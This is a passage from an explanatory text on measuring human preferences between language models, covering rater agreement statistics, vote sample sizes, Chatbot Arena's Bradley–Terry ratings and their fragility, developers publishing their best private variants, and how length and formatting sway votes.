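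Cheating with AI agents has also become cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI agents through a survey, including three that cost nothing beyond electricity on a suitable computer. No single check reliably caught all nine, and written answers distinguished them from people better than timing or ratings did. A preference study that collects only clicks has no written answers to examine, so asking judges to explain a few of their votes is worthwhile.

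### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who flip coins will agree on half of their choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers.

| | Judge 2 chose A | Judge 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 chose A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Judge 1 chose B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

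The two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs. If they had chosen independently at the same overall rates, both would have chosen A on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of pairs and B on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, for a chance agreement of 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it allows for any number of judges and for missing votes. On a rating scale, it can count ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2.

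Percent agreement and kappa can both mislead when nearly every answer is the same. For *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether 200 pairs of test materials were acceptable. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, given how often each accepted a pair, was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. With only one rejection, the check could not show whether the judges would agree on which pairs to reject, so the kappa of 0 is not evidence that they were unreliable.

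Ties also lower agreement. The five remaining judges in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* had an alpha of 0.47 over 120 pairs, but 63% of their disagreements were about whether to call a tie rather than which output was better. When two judges both picked a winner, their kappa averaged 0.68.

Unanimity is a much stricter measure of agreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about 25% of turns. We would expect about the same result if each person independently gave the most common label 76% of the time, since 0.76⁵ ≈ 0.25.

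A study can rank models even when agreement between its judges is low. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), judges choosing between AI-written research proposals had an alpha of only 0.238, but leaving out any one judge did not change the order of the four models.

### Why judges disagree

Low agreement may mean that judges were careless, that the question was vague or that their tastes really differ. Researchers can learn more by showing judges some pairs a second time with the sides swapped.

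| Cause of disagreement | Same judge, same pair, later | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Answer often changes | Mistakes on pairs with an obvious winner |
| No real preference | Answer often changes | No such mistakes; more ties when allowed |
| Vague question | Answer usually stays the same | Less disagreement after researchers define the terms |
| Different tastes | Answer usually stays the same | Disagreement persists when the question is clear |

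The eight people who rated similarity of meaning in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* had an alpha of only 0.33. But when they rated a pair a second time, they gave the same rating 19 times out of 24, and the other ratings moved by no more than one point out of five. The low alpha is therefore probably due to different standards for how close two meanings must be, not carelessness, although they repeated the pairs in the same session and may have remembered some answers.

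Repeating a question can't show whether judges disagree because their tastes differ or because they read the question differently, since each judge may read it the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend also asking judges how they understood the question.

Preferences look less stable over longer gaps. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called an answer much better, but in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Such inconsistency also limits agreement between people, because if repeat judgements are independent, two people can't on average agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves.

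Careful raters can change their minds too. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored the same AI reply 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply was neutral on whether Kanye West was a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater was thinking about at the time.

### Sample size

Suppose people really prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, and researchers want to show that the figure isn't 50%. They usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and aim for an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). The number of decisive votes they need is

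n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. Because the gap is squared, small preferences take many more votes to detect. A true win rate of 60% takes about 190 votes, while 52% takes about 4,900. Ties add to the total, so if 64% of votes pick a winner, researchers need about 1,220 votes to get 780 decisive ones.

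The formula also assumes that votes are independent, but a judge who likes model A's style will tend to vote for it repeatedly. If each judge casts 20 votes and any two votes by the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, the number of votes required grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 1,520. It is better to have many judges who each cast a few votes. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* has 2,520 judgements, but they come from seven students who each answered six questions about 60 pairs of stories. In 12 of 18 analyses, votes varied more between students than between story pairs, so recruiting more students would probably have helped more than adding stories.

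### Rising standards

Choosing between two answers is a relative judgement, while voting "both are bad" is an absolute one, because it depends on what the voter considers good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied how these judgements change over time when the models stay the same. They used 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models with fixed versions.

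In their account, a voter sees answers of quality q₁ and q₂ and chooses "both are bad" when both q₁ and q₂ are below r, the minimum quality the voter requires. If r rises, voters will reject more pairs even though they still agree about which answer is better.

The votes fit this pattern. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month). That share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes, so the evidence for stable relative judgements comes mainly from 2024.

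Harder prompts could have produced the same rise. The voting log records the prompts' language and length, whether they involve code or maths, and several difficulty labels, but not their text. With these recorded features held equal, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts with no follow-up questions, it was 1.30. Unrecorded changes in the prompts could explain some of the rise, but they would need a far larger effect than the recorded ones to explain all of it.

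Chen and colleagues also checked whether changes to the website had caused the rise in "both are bad" votes. They found 56 changes to the voting page in the software's public history, 11 of them major. If these had caused the rise, the share of "both are bad" votes should have jumped at each change and stayed level in between. Instead, it kept rising between changes, by 1.03 to 2.61 percentage points a month depending on how they divided the period. The jumps at major changes were no larger on average than those at dates without a major change.

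The same voters, identified only by network address, became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. The data can't show whether people expected more or had become better at noticing flaws.

A developer that tracked only "both are bad" votes would have seen little progress. Across the whole site, they made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

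Chen and colleagues corrected for the drift by using unchanged models as a reference. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that from the model's own monthly change. If these votes rise by 8 points for one model and by 7 points among the reference pairs, only 1 point of the rise is specific to that model. Across 18 unchanged models, the correction cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Without it, 17 of the 18 would have appeared to get worse.

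The votes date from 2023 and 2024, so standards may now be rising at a different rate. Developers can measure the current rate by keeping a few old models in their comparisons. They should also keep the uncorrected figure, because a customer whose expectations have risen is less satisfied. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking every judge which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable.

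## From votes to a ranking

A research group called LMSYS started Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, in 2023. Vicuna-13b, a small model that LMSYS had trained itself, ranked first on the initial leaderboard, which Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published in *Chatbot Arena* after about a week of voting. Arena is now a company and reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. According to its *FAQ*, it earns money by selling evaluations to businesses and model developers, so some of its customers also have models in its rankings.

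Visitors to Arena compare two anonymous answers and can pick either one, call a tie or reject both. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking. Some models carry codenames because their developers have not released them yet. Arena keeps separate leaderboards for text, web development, images, video and several other uses.

### The rating formula

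The simplest ranking would list each model's share of wins, but that would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives every competitor a positive strength π and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Suppose A is twice as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C. A should then beat B 67% of the time, and B should beat C 75% of the time. A is six times as strong as C and should beat it 86% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly.

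Ratios of strengths are awkward to read, so Arena converts them to a scale on which they become differences. A model's rating R is 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant that is the same for every model. Substituting this into the formula gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a 100-point lead, 10^(−100/400) is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 64%. For a 20-point lead, the same calculation gives 1/1.891, or about 53%.

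| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Chatbot Arena set the level by fixing one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114, so a rating of 1,500 is not an absolute grade. Ratings also don't fall when voters as a whole become harder to please, as voters did in the study by Chen and colleagues, because the same voter judges both models in a pair.

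### Fitting the ratings

Arena's first leaderboard used Elo, the chess rating system, which has the same formula for expected wins but updates the ratings after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − E) points, where E is its predicted probability of winning and K is a constant, often 32. With K = 32, beating an equally rated opponent earns 16 points. Recent games count most, which suits chess because players improve or decline. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so the order of its votes shouldn't matter. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note that ratings fitted to all the votes together converge on the true values, while ratings updated one vote at a time never do.

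Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, meaning that software searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, a formula gives the rating gap directly. If A wins 64 of 100 votes, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points.

With more models, the software can't match every pair's result exactly, so it finds ratings that make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual total. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40. The fitted ratings put B 47 points below A and C another 47 below B. With these ratings, A is expected to beat B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time, although it actually won 60% of the votes against each. A's expected total still matches its 120 actual wins, but its expected win rates against B and C differ because all three models have to be placed on a single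 scale.

The formula covers only wins and losses, so Arena counts each tie as half a win for each model, as Showdown does. A 64% expected win rate therefore includes half of the expected ties. Counting ties this way brings ratings closer together. If model A wins 60% of the votes that aren't ties, it leads by 70 points when ties are left out. If 30% of all votes are ties, counting them as half-wins lowers A's share to 57% and its lead to 49 points. Arena also publishes a version without ties. In one 2026 snapshot, the gap between the top model and another Google model in the top ten was 29 points with ties and 36 without.

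Statisticians have more elaborate rules for ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, the judge calls a tie whenever the difference in quality is too small to notice. The Davidson model adds a separate term for ties, which is largest when two competitors are equally strong. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both models to Arena votes and found errors above 10% for ties, because each model uses the same tie setting for every pair. The errors fell about a hundredfold when the setting could vary between pairs, so closeness in strength is evidently a poor guide to how often two particular chatbots tie.

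The formula also extends easily to other influences on a vote. Arena adds terms for length and formatting to produce style-controlled ratings.

### How precise the ratings are

A rating depends on which votes happened to come in. For years Arena measured this uncertainty with the bootstrap. Its software drew a random sample from the real votes, equal in number and with repeats allowed, and refitted the ratings. After hundreds of repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's ratings formed its confidence interval. Arena has since replaced this method with a direct formula, which is much faster.

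A rough version of such a formula fits in one line. For a model that meets opponents of similar strength whose ratings are well known, the standard error is

standard error ≈ 347/√n points

where n is its number of votes. (The log-odds of a near-even contest have a standard error of 2/√n, and one unit of log-odds is 173.7 points.) A thousand votes give a standard error of 11 points and a 95% interval of about ±22. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes. The formula predicts ±10.4 for a model with 4,273 votes and ±4.7 for one with 20,779, close to the figures that Arena published for the top two models in the 2026 snapshot.

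| Raw rank | Developer | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |

The rank spread is the range of ranks a model could hold, given the intervals. Arena calculates a model's best possible rank by counting the models whose whole interval lies above its own and adding one. It calculates the worst by counting the other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own and adding one. The top model's interval runs from 1516 to 1536, and only two other intervals reach above 1516, so it could rank as low as third.

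Models ranked next to each other are often impossible to separate because developers have converged on similar quality. In this snapshot, first and tenth place were 29 points apart, which gives the first-place model an expected win rate of 54% against the tenth. Most users would not notice that difference in a day's work.

Rank spreads are conservative when comparing individual pairs, though. The second and third models' intervals meet at 1517, so Arena's rule allows the third to rank as high as first. But the gap between them is 11 points, with a margin of error of about √(5² + 6²) = 8 points if the errors are independent, so the second model is probably ahead. Someone choosing between two models should look at the gap and its margin of error, not at whether the intervals overlap.

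### Removing two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes would have to be deleted to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the votes with the largest effect, and refitted the ratings to confirm the result.

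Deleting two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview. Both deleted votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to weak models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because a vote moves a rating in proportion to how unexpected its result is. A loss to a model expected to lose 95% of the time lowers a rating almost twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model.

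| Votes from | Votes deleted to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The Chatbot Arena result is less alarming than it sounds. GPT-4-1106-preview had more votes than any other model, so two votes could hardly have moved its rating by more than a point. The two versions of GPT-4 were already practically tied, and a reader who checked the intervals would not have trusted their order. Professional basketball results were nearly as fragile, since 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the top team.

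Intervals don't fully solve the problem. On some leaderboards, Huang, Shen and colleagues found that a model with sole possession of first place, even after allowing for bootstrap intervals, lost that status when they deleted a small share of votes. Bootstrap intervals account for random variation in votes, but not for a few votes that are wrong in the same direction, whether through carelessness or an attempt to rig the result.

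The MT-bench votes produced the most robust ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues attribute this to its expert judges and its 80 carefully written questions. But MT-bench compared only six models, and they also found that rankings are more fragile when ratings are close. Wide gaps between the six models' ratings may therefore explain the robustness as much as the expert judges do.

### One scale for every kind of prompt

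A single scale cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. More commonly, one model is better at code and another at conversation, so their overall ratings depend on how many prompts of each kind voters send.

That mix has changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. It also found that 205 of 243 public models had practically stopped appearing in votes. Their ratings still depend on the old prompts, and so do the ratings of models that were compared with them. The change in prompts would do little harm if every model stayed on the site, since all of them would face the new prompts.

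A simulation of this problem used four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Most votes came from the first task at the start and from the second later on. When D retired halfway through, the final order of the models differed from the order when all four stayed. The simulation used extreme win rates, so it shows that the error is possible but doesn't measure its size on the real site.

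In 2023, voters on LMSYS's site appeared to prefer the March version of GPT-4 to the June version that replaced it. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) listed three possible explanations. The voters or their prompts might have changed, the retired version might have benefited from never being compared with newer models, or people might simply have liked it better. LMSYS put the old version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. This favours the third explanation, and any leaderboard can run the same test on a retired model that is still available.

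Arena reweights votes so that ratings stay unbiased however often it shows each model. Reweighting can correct for a pair of models that was compared too often, but not for the lack of votes on new kinds of prompts once a model has been removed from the site.

### One ranking for many voters

A rating also averages over people. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested how well the average represents individuals. They used an early public release of Arena votes by 13,383 people and fitted a separate ranking for each of the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. They compared each personal ranking with the overall one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

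Under Bradley–Terry, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of the voters had a correlation below 0.1. Under Elo, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

Both averages come from the same votes, so the voters' tastes can't explain the difference between them. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences and that Elo smooths them toward the aggregate. But they calculated each person's Elo ratings from that person's votes alone, so there was no aggregate to smooth toward.

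Sparse data is a better explanation. These voters sent an average of 59 different prompts, and the dataset covers 20 models, so a typical voter saw each model about six times. If one model won its only vote and another won nine out of ten, all against average opponents, Bradley–Terry would rank the first model higher. It has no finite rating for that model, because a higher rating always fits a perfect record better. Elo would give the first model 16 points and the second about 100. With so few votes, a plain Bradley–Terry fit puts models with short lucky or unlucky records at the extremes, and the resulting order is largely noise.

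The 0.43 is also lower than it would be with more votes. Suppose everyone had identical tastes and the 20 models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points. With six votes per model, a personal rating would have a standard error of about 140 points, so its correlation with the true ratings would be around 100/√(100² + 140²) = 0.58. Uncertainty in the opponents' ratings would lower it further. Under these assumptions, people who agreed completely could produce a figure not far above 0.43. Noise probably accounts for most of the gap between 0.43 and 1. Real differences in taste may account for some of it, but these votes are not enough to determine how much.

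A better test would split each person's votes into two halves and fit a ranking to each. If the halves agree with each other more than either agrees with other people's votes, the person has distinct preferences. Gârbacea and colleagues instead predicted each person's ratings from their writing style and the topics they asked about. Under Elo, the error was 35% lower than when the prediction for everyone was the average ratings. However, the researchers tested the predictor on only 18 people and had chosen its design by its error on the same 18. The topics someone asks about also reflect what they need more than what they like.

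### What matching answers to people could gain

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used 115,396 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how widely tastes vary across the whole population, rather than fitting a ranking for each voter. They then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from that estimate and calculated which of ten models' answers each user would prefer on 4,916 prompts. They always compared against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user.

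| What the system does | Win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Picks the average user's favourite of ten models' answers | 54% |
| Picks this user's favourite of ten models' answers | 65% |
| Picks this user's favourite of ten Gemini answers | 61% |
| Gives each user one model, knowing their tastes | 55% |
| Gives each user one model, after learning from 40 votes | 53% |
| Tells Gemini the user's tastes in the prompt | 68% |

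The best model differed from the overall favourite for 53% of simulated users. Yet giving each user their own best model won only 55% of the time, because the top models are close together and a user's best model is rarely much better than the overall favourite. The overall ranking is therefore a less harmful guide than one might expect from the 53% figure.

Most of the gain comes from choosing among finished answers. Ten attempts by Gemini provide about two-thirds of the utility gain that ten different models do. Producing ten answers to deliver one is expensive, so the approach in the last row of the table may matter more in practice. With that approach, a company can keep one model and tell it that a user likes short answers or tables. That result comes from a smaller test with 100 prompts, and links account for 42% of the gain. Links count toward the estimate whether or not they work,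 so some of that gain may not be real.

No one judged the personalised answers, so all the win rates in the table depend on the estimated preferences. Fradkin and colleagues also can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in what the same person wants from one vote to the next. This matters because a system can learn only lasting tastes from past votes, and participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their choices within days.

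### Publishing the best of several tests

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. Singh and colleagues argue that this lets developers inflate their ratings by testing several variants and publishing only the highest-rated one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, ten from Google in the first three months of that year, and none from academic laboratories.

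Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,450 and a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the one that scores highest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true rating, so the published variant will appear to score about 1,465. This 15-point boost is as large as the gap between first and third place in the 2026 snapshot. The expected boost would be 6 points with two variants and about 20 with 27.

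Variants usually differ in quality as well, so part of the gain is real. If the ten variants' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will on average appear 22 points above the middle of the group, with 11 of those points due to quality and 11 to luck.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site. Several of them worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model that works with images. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

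Private testing also yields data. Testing three variants instead of one raised a tester's share of Arena prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so one month's prompts are useful training data for winning votes the next month. Training a model mainly on Arena data raised its win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, but barely changed its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Arena correctly objects that this experiment doesn't measure gains on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes. Still, training on Arena's own prompts would very likely help there too.

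In the known case, Llama 4, the main complaint was about which model Meta had entered, rather than about luck. The version on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, differed from the model that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. More votes would not have solved this problem, because even a perfectly accurate rating would have been for a model that the public couldn't get.

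### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also disputed the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another, and Arena pointed out that such figures depend on a spread of ratings that the researchers chose. Arena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The arithmetic above gives about 14 for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible, and a gain of that size is enough to move a model several places near the top of the ranking.

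Arena noted that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and that the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the highest of several scores is exploiting that noise.

Arena's strongest argument is that the advantage fades. A score of 1,465 that is 15 points too high by luck rests on about 1,200 votes, the number that produces a 10-point error. If voters then add 2,000 votes and Arena pools them with the old ones, the expected excess falls to about 6 points. It would be zero if Arena used only the new votes. The advantage is largest in the days after a release, when the press reports the ranking and a high score matters most to the developer.

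The rules have since become stricter. At first, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied the mark to every model that had collected votes before release, however many variants its developer had tested. A developer that wants a score published at an early release on the site must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

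Arena kept these rules in its policy of autumn 2026. The policy calls for "enough" new votes without giving a number. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw any unreleased one, and Arena gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Publishing every score would let outsiders see how many variants lost, which they need to know to work out how much of a winner's lead is due to luck.

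## What moves a vote: content, formatting, length and flattery

An Arena rating summarises how often people choose a model's answers, but not why. Voters see an answer's length, headings and tone along with its content, and any of these could decide the vote. Researchers who try to separate these effects mostly analyse existing votes, so they can find which features are associated with winning, but not whether changing a feature would change the vote.

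### Adding style to the rating formula

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula. On Arena's rating scale, the new formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = (R_A − R_B)/173.7 + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here s is the log-odds that A wins. Its first term is the gap between the two models' ratings, converted to log-odds at 173.7 rating points per unit. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one of four features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), number of headings, number of lists and number of bold phrases. Each γ is a coefficient that measures how strongly that feature is linked to winning. Software estimates the coefficients and the ratings together from the same votes. If two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero and the formula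 is the same as before.

To calculate z, the software divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. The software then rescales the result so that 1 means one standard deviation across all the votes.

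Huang and colleagues list the coefficients Arena published in 2024, including 0.249 for length. Suppose models A and B have equal ratings and their answers have the same formatting, but A's answer is one standard deviation longer. Then s = 0 + 0.249 × 1, and A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.249)), or about 56%. The extra length has the same effect as a rating lead of 0.249 × 173.7 ≈ 43 points, which is more than the 29 points that separated first place from tenth in the 2026 Arena snapshot.

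When Arena first applied style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjusted ranking has been the default since May 2025. Scale AI also controls for the time an answer takes to load, and Arena has a version that also controls for how positive an answer sounds.

The coefficients vary a good deal between sets of votes. Huang and colleagues estimated them twice, in separate rounds of voting on models that AI agents had trained.

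| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, first round (795 votes) | Second round (1,096 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

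Bold text appeared to affect votes in the first round but not in the second. Some of this difference is noise, because there were so few votes. The models and questions had also changed. Long answers also tend to contain lists and bold text, which makes it hard for the formula to separate the effects of length, lists and bold text.

### Bold text and varied vocabulary in French votes

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed a much larger set of votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The set has 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, covering 116 models with at least 100 votes each. In 11% of cases the conversation continued after the vote, so they measured only the text the voter had seen.

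They report each feature's effect as the change in an answer's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of that feature than its rival, with the models' ratings held equal. A 19% increase turns even odds into 1.19 to 1, a 54% chance of winning.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
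| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The estimates shrink because these features usually occur together. When headings are fitted alone, their estimate includes some of the effect of the lists and bold text that tend to come with them. Fitting all five formatting features together accounts for this overlap, and the figures for headings and lists fall by about 60%. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available. The smaller sample doesn't explain the further drop for bold text, because its figure on those same votes was 20.4% before Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language.

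Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. The share over a whole answer would fall with length because common words repeat, but the windowed share is almost unrelated to length. Varied vocabulary was still linked with winning when the researchers left out grammatical words such as articles (+11.7%) or capitalised words, to exclude most names (+13.3%). It may reflect content as well as style, since an answer that discusses more specific things needs more different words.

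Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Controlling for every measured feature moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, although the adjusted ratings still correlated at 0.93 with the raw ones. Models can move this far because many have nearly equal ratings.

### Is style a bias or part of the quality?

Style control may penalise answers for features that make them better. A longer answer may cover an exception or show its working, and headings may help a reader find the relevant part. Li and colleagues conceded in 2024 that a step-by-step explanation could raise both length and quality. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affected model judges through the amount of information in an answer, which supports this objection, at least for model judges.

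Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusted rankings agree better with benchmarks that don't depend on votes, as they should if style is only a distraction. The table gives the rank correlations for three of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | All features controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
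| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks tested, and full control lowered it on six. Each drop from formatting control could be due to chance, and the seven results aren't independent because the benchmarks share many of the same models. The Epoch comparison also omits two important cases. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard, style control moves GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable only because they already expected GPT-5.3 to be better.

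These results don't support the idea that an adjusted ranking measures capability better. They don't prove the objection either, because benchmarks that check a final answer can't measure how well formatting helps a reader.

Length control did improve agreement with human votes in an earlier case. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated what a model judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Because Arena's ranking is based on human votes, this is evidence that the judge had favoured length more than people did, but not that people favoured it too much.

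Some details of the French votes suggest that people reward formatting where it is useful. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests. If voters liked code blocks only as decoration, the blocks should have helped about equally on both. However, Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with keyword rules that nobody has checked on these data.

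Bold text seems to matter most for first impressions. With all features in the formula, it raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one question, but by 3.1% when they had asked several. The effect of vocabulary variety barely changed (16.2% and 13.7%). Voters who have seen more of each model may rely less on visual cues. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

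An experiment could settle much of this by showing some voters an answer with formatting and others the same answer without it. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending them in 2026. In the meantime, they advise arenas to publish both the raw and the adjusted rankings. The raw ranking is more relevant to someone who will read a model's answers unchanged, and the adjusted one is more useful to a company that will put the text into its own layout.

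### HUMAINE: one preference behind several ratings

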